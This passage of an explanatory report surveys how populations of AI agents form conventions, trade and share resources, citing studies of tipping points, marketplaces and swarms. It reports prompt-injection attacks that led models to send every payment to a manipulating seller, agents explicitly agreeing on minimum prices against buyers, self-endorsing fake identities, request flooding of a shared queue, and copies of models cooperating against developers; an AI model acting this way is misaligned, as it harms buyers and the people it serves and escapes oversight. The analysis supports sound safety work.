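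To test how stable a convention was, Ashery and colleagues started with every agent remembering only one letter. They then introduced a committed minority that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that made the whole population switch:

| | Population | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24 | 10 (42%) | None: it switched unaided |
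| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. A minority can succeed because agents judge by small samples. Suppose each ordinary agent uses the letter it met most often in its last five encounters. Some agents will meet the new letter three times by chance and adopt it, so other agents then meet it more often. Under this rule, a committed minority of about 17% is enough to change the norm in a large population.

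The figures in the table come from one pair of letters, old models and between three and ten runs per case. For three of the models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might succeed given more time. Agents met at random, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the critical share changes with network structure and agents' movement. The more reliable finding is that the threshold varies greatly between models and even between two equally arbitrary letters.

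### Why these thresholds do not apply to social dilemmas

A committed minority can start a shift to a new convention, which the others then have reason to adopt. In a well-mixed social dilemma, however, a minority committed to cooperating never gives the others a reason to cooperate.

Cardillo and Masuda simulated 10,000 agents playing different games, with fairly strong selection (β = 10). In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, committed cooperators had almost no effect until they made up about 15% of the population. Above that share, everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had little effect at any share tested, up to one half. In the snowdrift game, adding more of them reduced cooperation among the other agents, who exploited them.

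For the donation game, the Fermi equations give a cooperating share of z/(e^(βc) − 1) among ordinary agents, where z is now the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent. The share grows in proportion to z until everyone cooperates, with no sudden jump. With c = 1 and ten committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents, 6% of ordinary agents cooperate at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.1. If the committed cooperators leave, cooperation dies out, whereas a new convention would survive without the minority that introduced it.

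Committed defectors need a critical mass only where something sustains cooperation, because in a well-mixed dilemma defection spreads without them. In the earlier example of agents that drop defecting partners, cooperation had the higher payoff as long as more than 25% of agents cooperated. If the other agents always chose the behaviour with the higher payoff, committed defectors would have to make up three quarters of the population to destroy cooperation. Under weak selection, far fewer could be enough, as the first table in this section shows. A figure such as 25% from a naming game is therefore a poor guide to how many committed defectors it would take to destroy cooperation in a market.

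### What small tests miss

The naming game also shows that tests on a few agents can be misleading when many will be deployed. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups ranging from two agents to many thousands. Running a language model for every move would have been too expensive, but with two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

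The word pairs came from research on social bias, though in the game they were only labels. In small groups, chance had a large influence because a few early matches could decide which word won. In larger groups, early luck averaged out and small asymmetries in the model's responses decided the outcome. For example, GPT-4o agents showed no initial preference between "African" and "White", but as the groups grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%.

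Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word. That size depended on the model and the words, from two for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A few combinations behaved differently. For example, large Llama populations never fully agreed on either "old" or "young".

Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his" also diverged in groups, with Qwen and Phi-4 populations settling on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

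Testing one agent can therefore predict the wrong outcome, and testing a small group can make a predictable system look random. A developer who ran ten small groups of GPT-4o agents might see six settle on one word and four on the other, and conclude that the model was nearly neutral, even though a large deployment would choose the same word every time. If one of the options were harmful, a failure that occurred in a third of small trials might disappear or become certain in a large deployment.

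More repetitions at one population size would not reveal this. Developers need to test several sizes, ideally until the results stop changing. The method that Flint and colleagues used makes this possible with little computation when an agent has few possible histories. Deployed agents have far richer histories, and the study covered only identical agents in a game without a dilemma. But size can also matter in dilemmas, as it did for Gemini's strategies in the common-pool game that Willis and colleagues ran.

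Small groups also give only a rough estimate of how many committed agents a system can withstand, because in a group of 24, each additional committed agent raises the committed share by about four percentage points.

### Why general distrust is no remedy

A committed agent can also do harm by lying. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things relevant to the decisions, and the instructions included no warning that a source might be unreliable. The model could detect the liar only by noticing that that scout's reports contradicted the others.

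Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. This might suggest that the weaker models should trust other agents less.

In a second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but individual members also held private facts that together showed the other to be better. To choose correctly, the agents had to share their private facts and believe each other. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups using the other models did so in only 17–36%, below the 50% expected from chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

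If agents accepted only claims that a second source confirmed, they would expose many of the scout's lies, because the scouts' reports overlap. But they would also discard any decisive fact that only one member of the group knows. More trust would have the opposite effects. Anthropic also concludes that adjusting a general level of trust to fix one failure makes the other worse.

Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that better judgement can reduce both failures. Agents need to weigh a source's past accuracy, its interest in the outcome and whether anyone else could have known what it reports. The voting results do not show how often agents kept a fact to themselves or how often the others ignored a fact that was shared, and these problems need different solutions.

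### Limiting committed minorities, and what it costs

**Separating groups** limits how many agents a committed defector can reach. Suppose 5% of agents are committed defectors and a single one is enough to end cooperation in its group, as under the strictest form of reciprocity. If groups form at random, about 81% of groups of 4 contain no committed defector, compared with 4% of groups of 64. But agents in small groups have fewer partners and lose the benefits of goods that many can share.

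Separation works less well for conventions, because a minority needs fewer agents to overturn the convention in a small group. If the threshold is 21%, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a minority needs about 50 agents in a population of 240, but only about five in one of ten equal groups. Separate groups may also settle on different conventions, which causes trouble when their agents need to work together.

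**Limiting reach** means capping how many messages an agent can send or how many others it can deal with. In a group of 24, an agent ten times as active as each of the others accounts for about 30% of their encounters, which could be enough to tip a convention. A cap at the normal level of activity would cut this to about 4%. The cap would also slow harmless busy agents, and an owner could get around it by running the agent under several identities.

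Limits on reach can weaken good influences too. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes a simulation of 80 agents on a network with hubs, where a language model wrote messages meant to increase cooperation. One version screened out frightening and exaggerated messages and reduced the influence of the rest. Average exposure fell from 1.24 to 0.14 on the study's scale, and cooperation fell from 87% to 77%. The formula for the agents' behaviour made cooperation rise with exposure, so the simulation illustrates this effect but does not measure how large it would be among real agents.

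**Withdrawing help** does not require knowing who is defecting. In *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues, 2017), each agent becomes less willing to help anyone as its accumulated payoff falls. An agent that keeps losing therefore helps less and less until its losses stop. Because partners are anonymous, it also withdraws help from cooperators, who may then help others less.

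The most direct remedy is to exclude committed defectors, if an operator can identify them. When they are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can exclude more harmless agents than defectors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are committed defectors, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The operator would exclude 45 committed defectors and about 48 harmless agents.

Leaving individual agents to avoid defectors may achieve nothing unless certain conditions are met. *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (2021) models populations spread over linked locations. Avoiding defectors had no effect on the outcome until the model crossed certain thresholds, which depended partly on the network. Beyond those thresholds, cooperators came to dominate some well-connected locations, but not the best-connected ones.

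Excluding every defector could also weaken a population's defences. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) models a population in which a few defectors keep agents that help everyone from displacing agents that reward only good behaviour. Without defectors, agents that help everyone could spread, as they can under image scoring. In a market, these agents would save tokens by not checking partners' records, which could help them spread faster.

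## Agent marketplaces: identity, matching and collusion

Excluding a defector achieves little if its owner can register it again under another name. This is a serious problem in open marketplaces, where agents trade with strangers on behalf of people and companies.

A marketplace is a population structure, and four of its features matter for cooperation. The search system determines which buyers and sellers can find each other. Pairs may trade once or many times. A rating or other record may follow an agent from trade to trade. New agents may enter freely, or only after a check or a payment.

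In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold for employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 people took part with $100 each, and Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Every agent belonged to a colleague, so cheating would have had consequences outside the market. In an open market, by contrast, a buyer may know nothing about a seller except its rating.

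### Starting again under a new name

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed what happens when people can freely change their names. They had early internet sites such as eBay in mind, but their analysis applies even more to software, which can create new identities automatically.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but not which player is using that name. After each round, new players replace a fraction α of the players.

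If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who defects then gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, so cooperation is stable. If players can change names freely, a defector can come back as a newcomer and receive full cooperation.

Established players can sustain cooperation by sometimes defecting against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. It makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. If players instead threatened to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, cooperation would collapse in a large population, because somebody will always make a mistake or want to cause trouble.

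The dues are larger when players leave sooner. With a large population and rare mistakes, their formulas give:

| Average stay | How often established players defect against newcomers | Average payoff (1 = full cooperation) |
|---|---|---|
| **10 rounds** | 58% | 0.95 |
| **5 rounds** | 69% | 0.89 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which established players exploit newcomers. An established name must be worth more than a new one, or players would defect and start again under a new name. Exploiting newcomers is the least wasteful way to create this difference, because part of what they lose goes to the established players. Honest newcomers lose out only because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

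### What re-entry has to cost

Suppose a seller gains g more by cheating than by trading honestly, and then re-enters under a new name at a cost of f. As a newcomer, it also loses trade worth d before buyers trust it again. Cheating pays unless

f + d ≥ g.

For example, suppose an honest sale earns 5, a fraudulent one earns 25 and a new registration costs 1, so g = 20 and f = 1. Newcomers get half as many orders as established sellers during a probation period. If an established seller would make six sales in that period, a newcomer loses three, worth 15. Starting again then costs 16, which is less than the 20 gained by cheating, so cheating is profitable. If the period is extended so that an established seller would make eight sales, the cost rises to 21, which is just enough to deter cheating.

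A cheating agent may complete several fraudulent sales before its rating falls. If it completes three, it gains 60, and the probation period must last 24 sales instead of eight.

The gain from cheating can also grow as a seller's reputation improves. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as an asset that attracts business. A well-regarded agent has more to lose, but customers entrust it with more that it could steal. A long record therefore guarantees good behaviour only if rebuilding it would be slow or expensive. People face the same temptation when they are about to leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they exit.

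### The burden on honest newcomers

Probation also reduces honest sellers' profits. In the example with eight sales, each newcomer loses 21. That is about 1% of the profit of an agent that would otherwise make 400 sales, but more than half the profit of one deployed for only eight. Many software agents exist for a single task, so a long probation could keep them out altogether.

An entry fee wastes less than lost trade because somebody receives the money, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor users. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay ten rounds on average and poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop rich players from defecting and re-entering, but a poor player gains only 10 from its entire stay.

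A deposit is easier on honest sellers because they get it back. If a cheat loses its deposit 80% of the time, a deposit of 24 replaces the whole probation period in the example. But somebody must decide who has cheated, and sellers need the money upfront. Gatta and colleagues add that larger deposits raise the cost of operating honestly, which can affect how much effort honest agents put into their work.

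Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated shop where both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods and chose what quality to advertise. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented quality. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, and buyers could pay a small fee to challenge it. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit. This system reduced deception and made the market more valuable to its participants.

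Another solution, proposed by Friedman and Resnick, is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person a single permanent pseudonym per market. A cryptographic technique called blind signatures lets the intermediary confirm that somebody has only one pseudonym without learning which one it is. People could still trade under other names, but others would distrust those names. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues.

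For AI agents, the permanent identity could belong to the owner. A short-lived agent would then start with its owner's record and skip probation, and an owner could not escape a bad record by replacing the agent.

### One operator with many agents

In a Sybil attack, someone who can easily create identities runs many at once and has them praise one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned from the Gradient Institute, describes how this could happen without a malicious owner. An agent might register extra identities and endorse itself to improve its reputation. The report recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a rating system can disregard endorsements that all come from one owner.

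False reviews already appear to be common in open agent registries. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. The study flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on three blockchains as part of coordinated campaigns. These percentages depend on how well the detection method works, and they come from a system with few genuine reviews, since *Anduin* (2026) puts voluntary ratings on blockchains at under 4,000 in total.

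*Anduin* proposes calculating ratings from payments that agents have made, using 157 days of records from x402, a payment system for agents. This makes false praise more expensive, but an operator that pays its own agents gets most of the money back. With a 2% fee, 100 fake purchases of 1 unit each cost the operator only 2 units. The ratings are therefore reliable only if fake purchases cost more than the extra business they bring.

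*AgentValve* limits the damage that false identities can do. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each of the others, and these limits form a network. If honest agents extend a total of 50 units of trust to a group of false identities, the group cannot take more than about 50, however many members it has. The drawback is that honest newcomers also start with little trust.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one operator ran several of the twelve sellers. Twelve language-model buyers each saw up to five listings at a time. The operator's agents advertised poor cars as good ones. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

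With three false sellers, the operator earned less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it earned between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, making about six bids per round instead of ten. Some of this drop must have come from having only three honest sellers left.

Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and false sellers' ratings fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. With six false sellers, telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and rating cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%. Each setting had only three runs.

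### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies how well agents choose between sellers in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

The researchers invented customers and businesses for two markets, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The assistants had to find a suitable business at the lowest price.

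When the search system returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own queries and work through pages of results, but their results were still better than those from choosing the cheapest business with the right menu.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants in five ways: fake credentials, invented customer reviews, warnings about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. In the stronger kind, businesses used a fake emergency alert to claim that rival restaurants had caused food poisoning or were under criminal investigation.

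Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, although the emergency alert sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulating business. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking matters less than the large differences between models in the same market.

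The market had no ratings and no repeat trade, so a dishonest business could not lose future customers, and buyers had only their assistants' judgement to protect them.

With every model, assistants also favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If owners copy the most profitable sellers, this bias would select for fast replies, even where slower sellers were cheaper or more honest.

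### How many sellers a buyer compares

In *Magentic Marketplace*, more choice left buyers worse off. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a buyer that can reach 100 sellers may choose among very few. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all the businesses it saw but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses fills an assistant's working memory and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

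Sellers can also behave differently when customers compare more of them. In a second experiment by Karten and colleagues, five firms sold the same product for a simulated year. Simple programmed customers each looked at one, three or five firms and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three, 87% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those running on GPT-5.4 undercut each other until they went bankrupt. The survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. All the firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived, and they charged about twice their cost.

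The researchers then told some firms to keep their prices above cost even if competitors cut theirs. This prevented most bankruptcies when customers saw only one firm. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms still failed, even if every firm had the instruction.

Karten and colleagues treat this restraint as a benefit because it keeps the market running. But a cartel also relies on sellers not following each other's price cuts. In the stable markets, prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times the cost of the product. A firm with a fifth of the customers needed to charge about 1.33 times cost to cover its daily overheads, not counting a tax on its cash. Prices at the upper end of the range were probably higher than the market needed to stay stable.

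### Separating agent markets from the human economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, consider how to stop failures in agent markets from harming everyone else. They classify agent economies by whether they emerge by accident or by design, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is permeable or impermeable. They expect the default to be an accidental economy with a highly permeable boundary.

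Their main worry about permeability is contagion. In the 2010 flash crash, automated trading programs appear to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents that trade faster than people can react might cause similar crises elsewhere.

One proposal is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, with some human oversight, so that losses in the agent market would spread less easily. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate currencies for different communities or purposes, so that a failure in one would not bring down the others. They accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to obtain things that people want.

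They also propose three levels of supervision. Automated overseers would watch for fraud and unusual activity, a second system could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and people would decide the hardest cases. The researchers recommend testing such markets on small, well-defined tasks first, such as managing a university's energy use.

For identity, the proposal includes signed digital credentials that record an agent's achievements, such as completed sales. A buyer has to trust whoever issued the credential, so an operator could try to set up false issuers as well as false sellers. The proposal also requires proof that a unique human is behind an account, to stop people from collecting benefits several times. It allows disposable, unregistered identifiers for temporary tasks, but these are cheap pseudonyms in Friedman and Resnick's sense, so buyers would have reason to distrust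 them.

Keeping agents separate from ordinary customers is hard because no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. A business may profit from connecting its agents to those customers even if the connection makes everyone less safe, which is a social dilemma.

A separate currency also does little to protect people outside the boundary from price-fixing. If agents inside agree to charge more for something people need, people outside will still pay the higher price.

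### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Sellers of identical goods face a problem like the traveller's dilemma. If they cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers bear the cost.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with three to eight agents that sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

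After losing every direct channel to each other, the agents could still see a public board of listings, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny.

The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers of identical goods also tend to charge the same price, though that price is closer to cost. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were, so the harm to buyers is unknown.

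Anthropic presents the result as an example of how similar agents can stop competing, but similarity doesn't always lead to cooperation. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

The results also seem to conflict with the price wars in *Agent Bazaar*. One difference is that sellers there had no shared channel and saw only a random sample of the previous day's prices. The model may matter too, since the Claude firms in that study also kept prices well above cost without being told to. Karten and colleagues mention that in another test, Vending-Bench Arena, leading models formed price cartels. Language models can therefore harm buyers through either price wars or collusion, and a designer cannot assume that preventing one prevents the other.

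### Why the same features help honest trade and price-fixing

Honest trade and price-fixing both depend on future business. The seller in the earlier example earns 5 from an honest sale and an extra 20 by cheating. If it expects another order from the same buyer with probability w each time, cheating costs it 5w/(1 − w) in future profit. Honesty is therefore more profitable when w is above 0.8.

Now suppose that n sellers share a market equally at a high price, and the market continues for another round with probability w. A seller that undercuts takes all the customers until the others notice, L rounds later. After that, a price war removes everyone's profit. Keeping the price high is then more profitable if

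w^L > 1 − 1/n.

If the other sellers notice a price cut after one round, three sellers can sustain the high price when w is above 0.67, and eight can when it is above 0.88. Stable participation therefore supports both kinds of cooperation. Visible histories do too, because buyers can use past deliveries to avoid cheats and sellers can use past prices to catch whoever broke the agreement.

The two kinds of cooperation need different information and different relationships, however, and this gives a designer some room:

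| Design choice | Effect on honest trade | Effect on price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| **Make it easy to reorder from the same seller** | Helps, because cheating loses future orders | Can help existing sellers by making it harder for cheaper newcomers to win customers |
| **Publish whether sellers delivered what they promised** | Helps buyers avoid cheats | Little effect |
| **Publish every seller's current prices** | Helps buyers compare | Helps sellers detect undercutting |
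| **Give sellers a private channel** | May help them warn each other about fraud | Makes agreements much easier |
| **Require long probation or high entry fees** | Deters cheats from re-entering | Protects a cartel from new competitors |
| **Link each agent to a verified owner** | Exposes agents that vouch for themselves | Exposes "rival" sellers that belong to one owner |

Verified ownership looks like the best of these choices because it addresses both problems. It also lets a market shorten probation, so honest newcomers can enter sooner and undercut a cartel. It reduces privacy somewhat, though permanent pseudonyms could limit the loss.

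Delaying the publication of prices could also help prevent collusion. With w = 0.95, three sellers can sustain a high price only if they detect undercutting within seven rounds, and eight sellers only if they detect it within two. Sellers could still suspect undercutting when their own sales dropped, so a delay works best where demand fluctuates enough to hide the cause.

Buyers still need current prices, which sellers could quote privately. But a seller could then pose as a buyer to learn its rivals' prices, so keeping prices private also depends on making false identities hard to create.

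## Agent swarms: shared resources and communication structure

A swarm is a group of agents that work in parallel on a shared task or draw on a shared resource. Some swarms have one owner and one goal, such as 50 coding agents that a company assigns to one program. Others form without a plan, when assistants working for different people use the same service. A single owner gains nothing when one of its agents gets ahead of another, so it mainly faces a coordination problem, while agents that serve different people face a social dilemma.

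In a public goods game with four agents and m = 2, an agent that contributes 1 unit loses 0.5, but the group gains 1, so the agent will contribute if it pursues the group's total payoff but not if it pursues only its own. A common owner therefore removes the dilemma only if its agents pursue the total. An owner that tells each agent to finish its own job as fast as possible recreates the dilemma.

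### Sharing a limited service

Suppose ten assistants share a service that can answer 100 requests a minute and chooses which to answer at random when it receives more. If each assistant sends 10, the service answers all of them. If one sends 90 and the others still send 10, the one sending 90 gets about 50 answers and the others get five or six each. If all ten send 90, each is back to 10 answers on average, and the service has to reject 800 requests a minute. Rejecting requests also takes capacity, so in practice everyone ends up with fewer than 10.

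Something like this happened in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests, so the size of the loss is unknown. Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

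A single owner can prevent this with a scheduler. *HiveMind* (2026) applies three methods from operating systems and computer networks to coding agents that share an API. One controls which requests may enter, another sets a budget for each agent, and the third raises an agent's request rate gradually and cuts it sharply at signs of congestion. An agent interrupted mid-session by a failed request typically can't recover, and it has already used tokens and changed files.

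Agents with different owners can't rely on voluntary restraint of this kind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that if one agent limits its use of a shared resource, others will quickly take more than it does, and concludes that a shared governance framework has to enforce the limits. For example, a service could cap requests per owner, but it would need to know who owns each agent.

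### Common layouts

Swarms also differ in who communicates with whom. In the coordinator layout, one agent divides the task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results, so the links form a star. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a peer layout, each agent exchanges messages directly with several or all of the others. Agents can also communicate through a shared board, such as a forum or a code repository, where each reads what the others have posted.

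*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that different layouts tend to fail in different ways. Chains lose facts on the way to later agents. A coordinator's standard for checking results can drift from what its workers are doing. On shared boards, later readers misunderstand what earlier agents meant.

The best layout depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, where workers can research separate questions, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, these teams scored 50% lower than a single agent. Across all six sets of tasks and all team layouts, the average effect was close to zero. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude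 Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and stronger models may need less help from a team or coordinate better within one.

The format of the information on a shared board can affect what agents do. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading about the others' positions. GPT agents always ended up aligned when they read numerical summaries and never did when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern in one setting.

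### Working on the same code

Anthropic tested shared boards on two kinds of work. In the first experiment, 45 agents with a shared board searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to separate sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws were found by both. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token, so the experiment doesn't show that communication made the search more efficient.

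The second experiment required more coordination than finding flaws, because the parts of a program have to fit together. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared repository. Agents submitted changes to be merged into the main version of the code. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents submitted 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

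Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both merged most changes and worked extensively on other agents' files. All the games the models built were bad. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as "CEO" made little difference.

### Identical agents and selection

Agents in a single-owner swarm often run on the same model with nearly the same prompt, so selection has little variation to act on. In the replicator equation, the share of cooperators, x, changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). For the same payoff difference, change is about 25 times slower when 99% of agents behave alike than when they are evenly split. If every agent follows exactly the same policy, the agent with the highest payoff was only lucky, and copying it does not change how the population behaves.

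As in the earlier models of competing groups, selection between teams can still favour cooperation within them. But in a team of identical agents, one bad update can turn every agent into a defector at once, leaving no cooperators to copy.

Identical agents don't reliably cooperate, either. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma (see the previous section), agents that all defected at once sharply reduced their own rewards.

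Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, also found frequent defection among identically prompted copies of three small models. In repeated games where each agent sought the highest personal score, Qwen3 cooperated in 22% of rounds, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito in 50%. When the agents were split into two competing teams and played both teammates and opponents, these rates rose to 32%, 43% and 55%, respectively. Most of the increase for Qwen3 and Phi-4 came from games between teammates. The team prompt also asked for a high team score in addition to a high personal score, so the increase can't be attributed to the interaction structure alone.

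### Shared errors

Similarity also makes it harder for a swarm to correct mistakes. Suppose five agents vote on a question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as for a single agent, if all five always make the same error.

Agents can make the same choice even about trivial things. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

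*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured the harm done by such similarity. Agents chose between server A, which could complete six jobs per round, and server B, which could complete two. In the main test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. All read a correct report that A was working again after being down, and none could see the others' choices.

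If seven agents chose server A and two chose server B, the group would complete eight jobs. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 instead sent nearly every job to A, completing six and leaving B idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent too many jobs to B, the smaller one, and completed 4.9 on average.

Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding. If the other eight all choose A, an agent that also chooses A succeeds with probability 6/9, while one that chooses B is certain to succeed. Selfish agents that knew the numbers and chose at random, each with the probabilities that served it best, would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Independent agents that all choose A with the same probability can average at most 7.40. Selfishness would therefore reduce the group's output by about 0.1 jobs, while making the same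 choice reduced it by 1.4.

Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not solve the problem. Giving agents different random numbers, with no instruction on how to use them, helped two of the models:

| Average jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
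| **GPT-6 Luna** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving each agent a number helped Sol and Gemini only when the numbers differed within the group. Haiku agents spread their jobs across servers only when they had an explicit rule linking each agent's number to a server. An owner can do even better by assigning the jobs directly, because random numbers sometimes send too many agents to one server.

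More information can make crowding worse. In another test, both servers worked throughout, and 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the last round. All 16 chose A, the ten whose requests failed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. The group finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the request counts.

Similar agents may also fail together in more serious ways. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews incidents from 2026 in which agents from more than one developer cooperated against their developers' intentions. Anderson argues that when something in a shared environment leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies are likely to misbehave too. A model that monitors a swarm should therefore differ from the agents it watches, and ideally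 come from a different model family.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Copies of one model can also come into conflict if their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic assigned three copies to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Only one version could be used, so this was a contest rather than a donation game, although all three would lose if the conflict never ended.

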